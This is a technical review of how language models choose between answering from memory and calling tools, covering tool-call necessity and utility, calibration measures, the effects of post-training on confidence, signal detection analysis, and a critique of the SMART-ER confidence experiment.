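| Llama-3.2-3B, word problems with large numbers | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 97% | 0.19 |

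The Llama model is the clearest example of the difference between need and utility. It failed 82% of the word problems without the calculator, so most of its calls were correct by the standard of necessity. But it used the calculator so badly that the calls made it fail nearly all the problems it could have solved alone.

Search also did harm by returning results about the wrong subject. When asked about "Sky Blue" without a search tool, GPT-OSS-120B wrote an accurate paragraph about the color. Its search returned results about Coventry City, an English football club with that nickname, and the paragraph based on them scored 0.58 instead of 1. When the model was required to search, 32% of the 150 topics on which it had scored at least 0.9 without search fell to a lower score band, while 44% of the other 350 rose to a higher one. Some of these changes would occur even if searching had no effect,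 because noisy scores tend to fall after a high measurement and rise after a low one.

The hindsight scores are also too high to be a realistic target. Suppose a model has an even chance of being right with the tool and, independently, an even chance without it. Picking the better outcome afterwards gives 75%, but no chooser could expect to beat 50% in advance. Wu and colleagues therefore call picking in hindsight an upper bound. The gap between 0.85 and 0.94 for GPT-5.5 thus overstates how much better its choices could have been.

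When the number of calls is limited, whether a choice is correct also depends on the other questions. With a limit of $K$ calls, the best policy uses them on the $K$ questions with the largest gains, so a helpful call can still be a mistake if it would have helped more on another question. Most of the models exceeded the limit even when the prompt stated how many calls remained, and all of them did when they had to work out the number themselves.

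Wu and colleagues also asked the models whether they needed help. The answers varied with the phrasing of the question and did not consistently match either true need or the models' own calls. A small classifier that reads the model's hidden state predicted need better for most models. With searches limited to 40% of the topics, it raised the paragraph score of one Qwen3 model from 0.74 to 0.78. Ranking may account for part of that gain, because the classifier could rank all the topics before making any calls, while the comparison kept the model's first calls in the order they came. Classifiers trained to predict utility were less reliable, probably because utility also depends on what the tool returns and how the model uses it.

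### A right final answer

The final answer is a poor test of whether a model chose correctly between answering and looking up, although it is the easiest thing to check and matters most to the user. With free use of a calculator, GPT-5.5 got every multiplication right, but it called the calculator on 66% of them when it could do 99% alone. Nearly all of those calls were unnecessary, yet a test of final answers would count them all as correct.

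A model can also make the right choice about a tool and still fail to answer. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) describes 500 questions that models can answer from memory, each paired with a tool that covers the same subject area but can't help. Making the tool available reduced the share of questions answered by six models from 98.2% to 63.5%. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although the model called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. So in at least two-thirds of trials, it correctly chose not to call the tool but still failed to answer. Researchers who scored those choices by the final answer would count them as wrong, even though the failure came after the decision about the tool.

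### Counting the cost

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, put accuracy and cost into one number:

$$\text{Utility} = \text{accuracy} - c \cdot \text{share of questions with a tool call}$$

This utility describes a whole policy, whereas Wu and colleagues measure the gain from a single call. Xu and colleagues set $c$ to 0.2 for a calculator, 0.4 for a search and 0.6 for asking a stronger model. On a set of trivia questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 62.5% of the time with no searches and 95.8% of the time when it always searched. With $c$ at 0.4, always searching has a utility of 0.558, which is worse than the 0.625 for never searching. With $c$ at 0.2, its utility would be 0.758, which is better. The ranking flips when $c$ is about 0.33, even if the model and the questions stay the same.

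The best policy usually lies between these extremes. The same paper criticizes methods that sort questions into "known" and "unknown", because many questions are uncertain, and the right choice for them depends on the cost of a lookup. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and a lookup costs 0.1 and leads to a right answer 90% of the time. Looking up is then worth $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ on average. Answering from memory is worth $q$, the model's unaided accuracy on the question, so looking up is better whenever $q$ is below 0.8.

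| Unaided accuracy $q$ | Value of answering | Value of looking up | Better choice | Chance that the ten-run rule labels it tool-necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | answer | 40% |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | answer | 80% |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | look up | 97% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | look up | 100% |

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses a closely related rule. It multiplies the value of a right answer by a discount $\gamma$ if the model looked something up, so retrieval is better when $\gamma$ times the accuracy after retrieval is at least the unaided accuracy. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 90% accuracy after retrieval, the model should look something up when its unaided accuracy is 81% or lower.

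At a $q$ of 0.85, the ten-run rule and the cost calculation usually lead to different choices. The rule requires near-perfect reliability from memory but doesn't account for whether the lookup is any more reliable. In this example the lookup is right only 90% of the time, so a model with a $q$ of 0.92 should answer directly even if the lookup were free.

At a $q$ of 0.7, looking up is the right choice even when memory would have given the right answer, because the model can't identify those cases in advance. Suppose a model gets 100 such questions, gives a lookup a probability of 0.99 on each, and looks up every answer. By expected value, all 100 choices are correct. About 97 would count as correct under the ten-run rule, and about 90 under a check of the final answers. Only about 30 would count under a test based on one unaided attempt, since memory would have given the right answer on the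 other 70. The 0.99 would therefore seem fully justified by expected value but badly overconfident by the single-attempt test.

An ideal chooser that knew these numbers would look up with near certainty whether $q$ was 0.7 or 0.1. Randomizing between the two actions would only lower its average score. For example, if it looked up with probability $1-q$, it would do so 30% of the time at a $q$ of 0.7 and score 0.73 on average instead of 0.80. The ideal chooser's probability of looking up would therefore be almost the same on both questions, even though it is seven times as likely to answer correctly from memory when $q$ is 0.7. That probability would also differ from its chance of being right after the lookup, which is 0.9 in both cases.

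## Telling right choices from wrong ones, and calibration

Whichever standard researchers use to mark choices as right or wrong, each choice ends up with a confidence score and a mark. The scores can be informative in two ways, either of which can occur without the other. They show *discrimination* if they tend to be higher on right choices than on wrong ones, and *calibration* if their values match how often the choices are right.

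### Measures of discrimination and calibration

The simplest measure of discrimination is the *difference in mean confidence*, the average score of the right choices minus that of the wrong ones. *AUROC* compares individual choices instead. It is the chance that a randomly drawn right choice scores above a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

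For calibration, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. Scores are perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$, a share $p$ of the predictions that score $p$ are right. To test this on a limited sample, researchers sort the predictions into bins by score. A *reliability diagram* plots the share right in each bin against confidence, so calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

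$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share right in } B_m - \text{mean score in } B_m\bigr|$$

The *Brier score* depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

Each row of this table describes 20 choices, 16 of them right. ECE uses ten bins of equal width.

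| Case | Scores | Difference in means | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | right: all 0.95; wrong: all 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.164 |
| Constant | all 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Mostly reversed | right: all 0.95; wrong: 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.169 |
| Two levels | ten at 0.90 (9 right); ten at 0.70 (7 right) | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.150 |

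The overconfident scores are higher on right choices than on wrong ones, and a threshold between 0.90 and 0.95 would catch every error. But the scores are poorly calibrated. Their mean is 0.94, while only 80% of the choices are right, and every choice that scores 0.90 is wrong. The constant scores are perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could pick out the errors because right and wrong choices get the same score.

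The mostly reversed scores have the same two averages as the overconfident ones, even though three of the four errors score higher than every right choice, because the one low-scoring error pulls down the average for wrong choices. Reporting only mean confidence on right and wrong choices therefore doesn't show that the score ranks them well. The two-level scores have a slightly larger difference in means than the overconfident ones but a much lower AUROC. The Brier score can't replace the other measures either, since it is almost the same for the overconfident scores, which identify every error, and the constant scores, which identify none.

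ECE also depends on the bins. The figure of 0.22 assumes that a score of exactly 0.90 goes into the bin that ends at 0.90. If the software puts it into the bin that starts there, all 20 overconfident choices share one bin and ECE drops to 0.14. Changing the bins can't lower it further, because ECE is never less than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Small samples also add noise. If a bin holds ten choices that are each right with probability 0.8, the share right has a standard error of 0.13, so even perfectly calibrated scores will usually have an ECE above zero.

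### Why a token probability might be calibrated

There is a reason to expect some calibration from a language model, and it lies in the way the model learns to predict text. For each token in the training data, the *cross-entropy* loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Suppose that in contexts of a certain kind, a share $\pi$ of the training examples continue with a lookup and the rest with a direct answer. If the model gives the lookup a probability of $p$, its average loss is

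$$L(p) = -\pi \log p - (1-\pi)\log(1-p)$$

and the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{dL}{dp} = -\frac{\pi}{p} + \frac{1-\pi}{1-p} = \frac{p-\pi}{p(1-p)}$$

The slope is negative when $p$ is below $\pi$ and positive when it is above, so the loss has a single minimum at $p = \pi$. With $\pi = 0.7$, overconfidence raises the loss from 0.61 at $p = 0.7$ to 0.76 at $p = 0.9$ and 1.39 at $p = 0.99$.

But $\pi$ is a frequency in the training examples, not a measure of what the model needs to look up. If the people or programs that wrote the examples searched on 70% of such questions, 0.7 is the best value for $p$ even if the model could answer all of them from memory. A model that learned this value and always took the more probable action would search every time and agree with the examples 70% of the time. Its confidence of 0.7 would be a calibrated estimate of that agreement, but it would be the chance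 that the choice was right only if the examples defined the right choice.

The derivation also assumes that the model can set $p$ freely for each kind of context. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) points out that, contrary to common belief, minimizing such a loss doesn't guarantee calibration when the choice of predictors is restricted. Too much flexibility can also be a problem. Guo and colleagues found that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further just by raising its confidence, which makes it overconfident on new examples. A 110-layer image classifier in their tests had an ECE of 16.5%.

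In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why large language models might be calibrated even though their training doesn't reach the lowest possible loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could reduce its loss by lowering its confidence whenever it is 70% confident. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They then assume, plausibly, that training on huge amounts of text leaves few of these easy improvements.

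For longer answers, the theory also requires the model to be able to predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing. A choice between actions at a single token easily meets this condition, because the next-token probabilities already are the distribution over actions. But the theory applies only to models trained with cross-entropy and to questions like those in their training data.

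To test the theory, they drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 such experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. *Base models*, which are trained only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and size made little difference. When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples.

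### What later training does to calibration

After pretraining, developers fine-tune most models that use tools on examples of good responses, still using cross-entropy, and then often apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects people's preferences.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, although replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. After RLHF, the models looked badly miscalibrated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar decline on part of MMLU, a large set of exam questions. GPT-4's probabilities for the answer letters matched their accuracy closely before post-training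 but much less closely afterwards.

A simple calculation shows why rewards can do this. Suppose again that a lookup is right in 70% of cases that the model can't tell apart, but that training now gives a reward of 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is

$$0.7\,p + 0.3\,(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4\,p$$

which is highest at $p = 1$, because randomizing lowers the average reward just as it lowered the ideal chooser's score. Training that fully maximized this reward would therefore produce a confidence of 1 in a choice that is right 70% of the time.

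Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, that unless training also rewards spreading out the probabilities, every optimal model puts all its probability on one correct output. Their proof shows only that some optimal model does this, because a model that divided its probability among several correct outputs would earn the same reward. Still, nothing in the reward discourages extreme confidence. As they trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for correct mathematics, its mean confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

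RLHF can also affect the probabilities for the first token of the reply, where many models decide whether to open a tool call. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the entropy of the first-token distribution fell steadily during RLHF, meaning that probability became concentrated on fewer tokens. The prompts were general instructions rather than tool-use tasks, so it is uncertain how far action probabilities change in the same way.

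If the cross-entropy explanation is right, fine-tuning on example responses should harm calibration less than training on preferences does. Consistent with this, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base Mistral-7B model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

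*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six newer models on MMLU. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and ECE by 13.1 points. Putting the questions into the chat format that the tuned models normally use added another 2.7 points to ECE. In total, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B. These ECE figures count the confidence in all four options, so they aren't directly comparable with an ECE computed from the chosen option alone.

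Instruction tuning improves calibration in some models. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on sorting requests by intent. This task is arguably closer to choosing a tool than answering exam questions is. Instruction tuning made calibration worse in five pairs and better in three. For Qwen2.5-3B, ECE fell from 0.220 to 0.085. With only 500 requests, small differences may be noise, but this one is large. Post-training often harms calibration, but a researcher can't assume that it has done so in a particular model.

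Calibration may also depend on the kind of tool. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) finds that tools that supply evidence make agents overconfident because the evidence is noisy, while tools that verify results give definite feedback and keep the reasoning grounded. A model that is well calibrated when it uses a code interpreter may therefore be overconfident when it uses search.

A model can be poorly calibrated after post-training and still separate right answers from wrong ones well. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, measured how well the average log-probability of an answer's tokens does this on trivia questions. AUROC was 0.843 for the base version of Llama-3-8B and 0.838 for the instruction-tuned version. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that post-training can leave the order of the scores almost unchanged.

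### Corrections that keep the ranking

If the probabilities rank choices well and only their values are off, a simple correction may be enough. *Temperature scaling* sets the softmax temperature $T$ to the value that minimizes cross-entropy on labeled examples held out from training. This reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for the 110-layer image classifier. Kadavath and colleagues used a $T$ of 2.5 on their RLHF models, which largely fixed calibration on three tests.

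Temperature scaling never changes which option is the most probable. With only two options, it also keeps questions in the same order of confidence, because $\sigma(\Delta z/T)$ rises with the difference $\Delta z$ between the logits. With three or more options, two questions can swap places in that order. *Isotonic regression*, another common correction, maps each score through a step function that never decreases. It can turn different scores into ties but can't reverse their order.

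Such corrections do change which choices pass a fixed threshold. Suppose the overconfident scores in the table come from choices between two options. With $T = 2$, the scores of 0.95 become 0.81 and those of 0.90 become 0.75, while AUROC stays at 1. A system that carries out every choice scoring at least 0.8 would carry out all 20 before the correction, but only the 16 right ones after it. With a threshold of 0.9, it would carry out all 20 before the correction and none after it.

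The corrected scores have a mean of 0.80, the same as the accuracy, but they still aren't calibrated, since choices at 0.81 are always right and those at 0.75 are always wrong. ECE rises from 0.22 to 0.30. Isotonic regression would do better by mapping 0.90 to 0 and 0.95 to 1. Neither method could make the constant scores separate right choices from wrong ones, because identical scores would all be mapped to the same value.

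Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, measured how such a correction affects lookups. The experiment used verbal confidence, a number that the model states along with its answer, instead of token probabilities, but the same logic applies to both. Three models answered questions that require several facts, each question four times, first with no documents and then with one, two and three batches of passages. Chhikara stored all the answers and confidence levels, then fitted an isotonic correction to answers given without documents to other questions.

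Chhikara then replayed the stored answers under a fixed rule. If confidence is at least 0.7, the system gives its answer. Otherwise it retrieves the next batch of passages, and if confidence is still below 0.7 after three batches, it gives no answer. Chhikara ran the rule once with the raw confidence and once with the corrected confidence. The answers and passages were identical in both runs, so only the correction could cause a difference. The table shows results before and after correction on two question sets, HotpotQA and the harder MuSiQue.

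| Model and questions | Right, of all questions | Right, of those answered | Answered | Retrievals per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4, HotpotQA | 42.1% → 46.3% | 42.1% → 83.1% | 100% → 55.7% | 0.07 → 2.44 |
| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | 15.9% → 3.3% | 15.9% → 45.5% | 99.7% → 7.3% | 0.26 → 2.92 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HotpotQA | 70.7% → 78.7% | 70.9% → 89.0% | 99.6% → 88.5% | 0.44 → 1.43 |
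| GPT-OSS-120B, MuSiQue | 45.6% → 28.9% | 49.9% → 80.3% | 91.4% → 36.0% | 1.16 → 2.59 |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 60.9% → 75.9% | 60.9% → 79.9% | 99.9% → 95.0% | 0.42 → 1.40 |
| Qwen3-235B, MuSiQue | 41.7% → 38.8% | 43.7% → 59.5% | 95.4% → 65.3% | 1.10 → 2.14 |

The correction made the given answers more reliable in every row, without improving the stored answers or their ranking. It also made the system retrieve more and answer less often. On MuSiQue, this reduced the number of right answers for all three models.

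Whether that is a loss depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On MuSiQue, Mistral gave about 16 right and 84 wrong answers per 100 questions with raw confidence, and about 3 right and 4 wrong with corrected confidence. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the corrected system is far better, even though it answers only about 7 questions in 100.

Mistral got even more answers right with the simpler policy of always retrieving all three batches before answering. It scored 83.0% on HotpotQA and 54.9% on MuSiQue. The passages always included the ones needed for the answer, mixed with distracting ones, so a real search engine would probably help less.

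The correction also stopped working as evidence accumulated. For Mistral's answers without documents, it reduced ECE from 44.2 to 2.5 percentage points. After three batches of documents, ECE was 15.4 points with raw confidence and 23.0 with corrected confidence. The other two models also did worse with the correction then. Documents change how often an answer with a given confidence is right, so a correction fitted before any lookup may not be valid after one.

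Even with perfect calibration, the rule would be incomplete, because confidence in the current answer doesn't measure how much another batch would help. One more batch turned a wrong answer into a right one in 17.7% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 3.6%, but these averages don't show which questions would benefit.

### Ability, bias and monitoring

A model can also make wrong choices because it leans too far towards one action, even if it recognizes fairly well which questions need a lookup. *Signal detection theory*, which comes from research on perception, separates these causes. Let $H$ be the share of questions needing a lookup on which the model makes one, and $F$ the share of the other questions on which it makes one anyway. With $z$ as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

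$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The theory treats the model as if each question gave it some amount of evidence that a lookup is needed, and it did a lookup whenever the evidence exceeded a threshold. The evidence follows one normal distribution for questions that need a lookup and another, equally wide, for those that don't. The *sensitivity* $d'$ is the distance between the two averages, and is 0 if the model can't tell the two kinds of question apart. The *criterion* $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. It is negative if the model favours lookups and positive if it favours answering directly.

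Applied to the calculator experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the formulas give these values:

| Model | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 | 0.58 | 54.0% |

Qwen3-8B has the best sensitivity but the second-highest mismatch rate, mostly because it is biased towards calling the calculator, which only 14.4% of the problems require. The theory predicts that with the same sensitivity and Qwen3-4B's criterion, its mismatch rate would be about 19%, the lowest of the four models. Changing the criterion would not solve Llama-3.2-3B's problem, because its sensitivity is below zero.

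A further ability, *monitoring*, is how well a model's confidence separates its own right choices from its wrong ones. AUROC measures this, but it also rises with sensitivity ($d'$). This happens even for an ideal chooser that is unbiased, faces both kinds of question equally often and bases its confidence on how far the evidence lies from the threshold. With a $d'$ of 1, it is right 69% of the time and its AUROC is 0.66. With a $d'$ of 2, it is right 84% of the time and its AUROC is 0.80, although its confidence uses all the evidence it has in both cases.

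*Meta-$d'$* adjusts for this. It is the sensitivity that an ideal chooser would need to produce the observed relation between confidence and correctness. Dividing it by the actual sensitivity gives the *M-ratio*:

$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

A value of 1 means confidence is as informative as it should be for a chooser with that sensitivity, and a lower value means some information is lost.

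Cacioli applied these measures to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On trivia questions, AUROC and the M-ratio gave opposite rankings. Mistral-7B had the highest AUROC (0.861) and the lowest M-ratio (0.85), while Gemma-2-9B had the lowest AUROC (0.752) and tied for the highest M-ratio (1.05). Cacioli recommends the M-ratio for choosing a model whose confidence will guide decisions, noting that when each model answers only the half of the questions on which it is most confident, Gemma gets 77.4% right and Mistral 70.7%. But Gemma was also more accurate on the full set of questions, with 60.0% right to Mistral's 42.7%. Filtering by confidence therefore raised Mistral's accuracy more, by 28 points compared with 17, as their AUROCs would suggest.

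Another problem with that study is that $d'$ and meta-$d'$ both depend on the log-probability of the answer. Here $d'$ measures how well this log-probability separates right answers from wrong ones, and meta-$d'$ uses it as the confidence, so the M-ratio compares two summaries of a single score. Calculating the ratio also requires assuming equally wide distributions. Of the three models for which Cacioli reports a check, Mistral fits this assumption worst, so its low ratio may partly be an artifact.

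The choice between answering and looking up suits the theory better, because $d'$ can be calculated from whether a lookup was needed and whether the model made one, without using confidence. But if the model decodes greedily and researchers measure its confidence by comparing the probability of a call with that of the best alternative, the same number still determines both the choice and the confidence. Testing whether the model monitors its choices then requires a separate signal, such as its reply when Sun and colleagues asked whether it could manage without tools.

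## Experiments that found higher confidence on correct choices

Qian and colleagues compared models' confidence on right and wrong choices, reading both the choice and the confidence from the same token. They defined the right choice using the process that had produced the training data, so the conclusions the comparison can support depend heavily on how they built that data.

### The SMART-ER dataset

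Each question in the SMART-ER dataset mixes parts that language models tend to handle well with parts they handle badly. The Math questions, adapted from a set of competition problems, combine hard computations with simple arithmetic. The Time questions combine fast-changing facts with slow-changing ones. The Intention questions are vague requests, such as finding the next music festival in "my city", which nobody can fulfill without asking the user for details.

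| Domain | Training questions | Test questions | Training steps marked as needing a tool | Main tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 2,671 | 400 | 13% | running code |
| Time | 1,287 | 100 | 20% | web search |
| Intention | 997 | 100 | 45% | asking the user |

GPT-4o broke each question into subgoals and marked each subgoal as needing a tool or answerable from knowledge, using annotations from the original datasets as a guide. Qian and colleagues dropped any question whose subgoals all had the same mark. GPT-4o then worked through the subgoals in order, writing a tool call or a piece of reasoning for each and adding a justification. In an example on the project's website, the step about Tim Cook includes the remark that this is a stable fact "within my training data." People checked 5% of GPT-4o's output at each stage and accepted more than 95% of that sample.

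It is unclear whose training data "my" refers to. GPT-4o wrote the justifications, and five models from Mistral-7B to Llama-3.1-70B then learned to imitate them. All five trained on the same marks, even though their abilities differed. The original Mistral-7B solved 17.25% of the Math test questions without tools and the original 70B Llama solved 70%, so there must be many subgoals that the Llama model can solve and Mistral-7B can't. A human reviewer can judge whether a mark is sensible in general, but not whether it fits Mistral-7B.

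*Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness* (2025) describes a training method that avoids part of this problem. The agent first explores tasks on its own. A rule then labels those attempts with special tokens, so the labels depend on what that agent did.

### Fifty decision steps

For the confidence experiment, Qian and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on the Time and Intention data with the three markers described earlier. They sampled 50 steps from the test questions of the two domains and recorded the model's confidence in the marker it chose. A choice counted as correct if it matched the marker in the dataset.

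Qian and colleagues report that confidence was consistently higher on right choices than on wrong ones. They conclude that SMART raises confidence in accurate decisions and improves the model's ability to identify when it can rely on its own knowledge. On the website, they make the stronger claim that the model "knows when it is right."

Qian and colleagues present the result as a chart, and their text gives no averages, measure of spread or count of the wrong steps. It also doesn't mention a comparison with an untrained model, which is necessary to support a claim about raising confidence. The original Llama couldn't be used directly for this comparison because it wasn't trained on the markers and would give them more or less arbitrary probabilities. But a researcher could prompt it to start each step with the ordinary word "reason", "search" or "ask" and measure the same gap. This would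 be fairly easy now, since Qian and colleagues have released the training settings for both models and the training data with the markers, including a fourth marker for running code.

### What a learned labeling rule would produce

Suppose the two models learned nothing about themselves and only picked up GPT-4o's habits in marking subgoals. They would still be more confident on right choices. Cross-entropy training pushes the probability of each marker towards its frequency in the training labels, as the derivation in the previous section showed. Let $s$ be the probability of the chosen marker, and suppose the training worked, so that a share $s$ of the choices with that score match the label. If $m$ is the average of $s$, then

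$$E[s \mid \text{right}] - E[s \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{m(1-m)}$$

The right side is positive whenever $s$ varies. For example, suppose half the steps are easy, and on these the model's confidence is 0.95 and its choice matches the label 95% of the time. On the other half, which are harder, both figures are 65%. Mean confidence is then 0.83 on correct choices and 0.69 on wrong ones. A partly trained spam filter would show the same sort of gap, so the gap does not by itself show that a model knows its own limits.

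The Time data seem to offer a particularly simple rule, which is to search once and reason in the other steps. The 1,287 training questions yield 2,574 training examples, two per question. One step in five needs a tool, and the five models in the main experiment averaged between 1.00 and 1.05 searches per test question. These figures fit a template of about five steps with one search. Qian and colleagues consider an average near one close to optimal because every Time question needs at least one search, and for the user it probably is. But once a search result is in the context, "reasoning" is almost always the right marker for the remaining steps, and a model that has learned the template can give that marker a probability near 1 regardless of what it has learned about Apple.

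The experiment left out the Math questions, on which the models' abilities differ most. It used questions about fast-changing facts, which any model should look up, and questions that depend on a user's unstated preferences, which no model can know. The marks for the right action are therefore fairly reasonable for both Llama and Mistral, more so than they would be for Math. However, a model can usually find the right action from the type of question, so the experiment is a weak test of self-knowledge.

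### The error on fifty steps

Even the existence of a gap is less certain than "consistently higher" suggests. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 40 of the 50 choices were right and 10 wrong, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. The mean of the wrong choices then has a standard error of

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.06$$

and the mean of the right ones about 0.03. The difference between the two means has a standard error of about 0.07, so its 95% confidence interval extends roughly 0.14 to each side. An observed gap of 0.10 would be compatible with no gap at all and with one of 0.24.

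One unusual step can greatly change the mean of a group of ten. If its score had been 0.3 instead of 0.9, the mean would have been 0.06 lower. The problem is worse with a more accurate model, because there are fewer errors to average. With five wrong choices, the standard error of their mean score rises to 0.09.

Steps from the same question also tend to be right or wrong together, so 50 steps can provide only as much information as considerably fewer independent ones. The phrase "50 decision steps from the test split of both domains" could mean 50 in total or 50 from each domain. If it means 50 from each, the standard errors would be about 30% smaller.

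Measuring the average confidence on wrong choices with a standard error of 0.02 would take about 100 wrong choices with the same spread, or about 500 steps if a fifth of the choices are wrong. The 100 Time test questions alone should contain about 500 steps if they follow the five-step template.

### Evidence from the models' behavior

Qian and colleagues have a stronger case than the chart shows. They took the 50 steps from held-out questions, so if the gap is real, the models learned something that carries over to questions they hadn't seen, rather than just memorizing marks.

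In their main experiment, which used no markers, training also improved the models' behavior. The table compares the original models, which could use tools freely, with the trained ones. GSM8K is the set of grade-school problems, and MINTQA asks about new or obscure facts. Neither was in the training data.

| Model and test | Calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Math | 3.90 → 0.60 | 13.25% → 22.75% |
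| Llama-3.1-8B, Math | 1.93 → 0.88 | 51.00% → 54.75% |
| Mistral-Small (24B), Math | 1.55 → 0.79 | 76.00% → 69.75% |
| Mistral-7B, Time | 1.67 → 1.00 | 49.00% → 64.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Time | 2.05 → 1.05 | 56.00% → 67.00% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 3.56 → 0.45 | 55.34% → 58.98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 2.53 → 0.76 | 83.17% → 83.40% |
| Mistral-7B, MINTQA | 6.46 → 0.99 | 10.31% → 25.77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MINTQA | 4.03 → 1.06 | 16.49% → 29.90% |

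Across all five models, training reduced calls and raised accuracy in nine of the ten Math and Time comparisons, with Mistral-Small on Math the exception. On Intention, four of the five models made more calls after training, and all five covered more of what the user had asked for. Training therefore raised the number of calls where the models had been asking too little and lowered it where they had been calling too much.

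It is harder to say how much of this comes from better choices about when to call. The original models often sent the same search query repeatedly, and the trained models did so less. This improvement in tool handling would cut calls and raise accuracy even if the models were no better at deciding whether to make the first call.

The overuse rate helps to separate the two because it counts a question only once, however many calls the model makes on it. On GSM8K, it fell from 66.20% to 37.77% for Llama and from 30.25% to 15.76% for Mistral. On Math, it fell from 12.47% to 7.77% for Mistral but only from 35.59% to 35.22% for Llama, although Llama's calls per question dropped by more than half. Llama evidently reduced its calls by making fewer on each question, or by making fewer on problems it couldn't solve alone. It barely learned to avoid the tool on Math problems it could solve alone, which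 is the ability that "self-aware" would most naturally describe.

### Several answers to the same question

In the SMART experiment, easy and hard steps could by themselves create a gap in confidence. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, reduced that problem by having each model answer every question five times. (This group is separate from the one behind *To Call or Not to Call*.)

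They first measured overuse and underuse of search in R1-Searcher and Search-R1, two versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained through reinforcement learning to write search queries while reasoning. The test questions came from four datasets in which each answer requires several facts. When the models had to answer their own search queries from memory and the preceding text, R1-Searcher answered 20.2% correctly and Search-R1 27.7%, so the searches for those queries were unnecessary.

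In steps without a search, 63% of R1-Searcher's statements and 34% of Search-R1's were wrong. The paper treats these errors as underuse of search, which probably overstates the underuse, because some may be reasoning mistakes that no search would have fixed.

For the confidence test, Wu, Zhang and colleagues used four smaller versions of Search-R1, made by training the base and instruction-tuned forms of Qwen2.5-3B with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. They measured confidence in each response by the lowest token probability in its search queries, then compared a high-confidence group of responses with a low-confidence one. Each cell in the table gives the share of right answers in the high-confidence group, then in the low-confidence group. An answer counts as right if it contains the reference answer.

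| Version | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, PPO | 0.184 / 0.168 | 0.096 / 0.096 | 0.152 / 0.114 | 0.038 / 0.038 |
| Base, GRPO | 0.249 / 0.234 | 0.112 / 0.104 | 0.327 / 0.289 | 0.085 / 0.056 |
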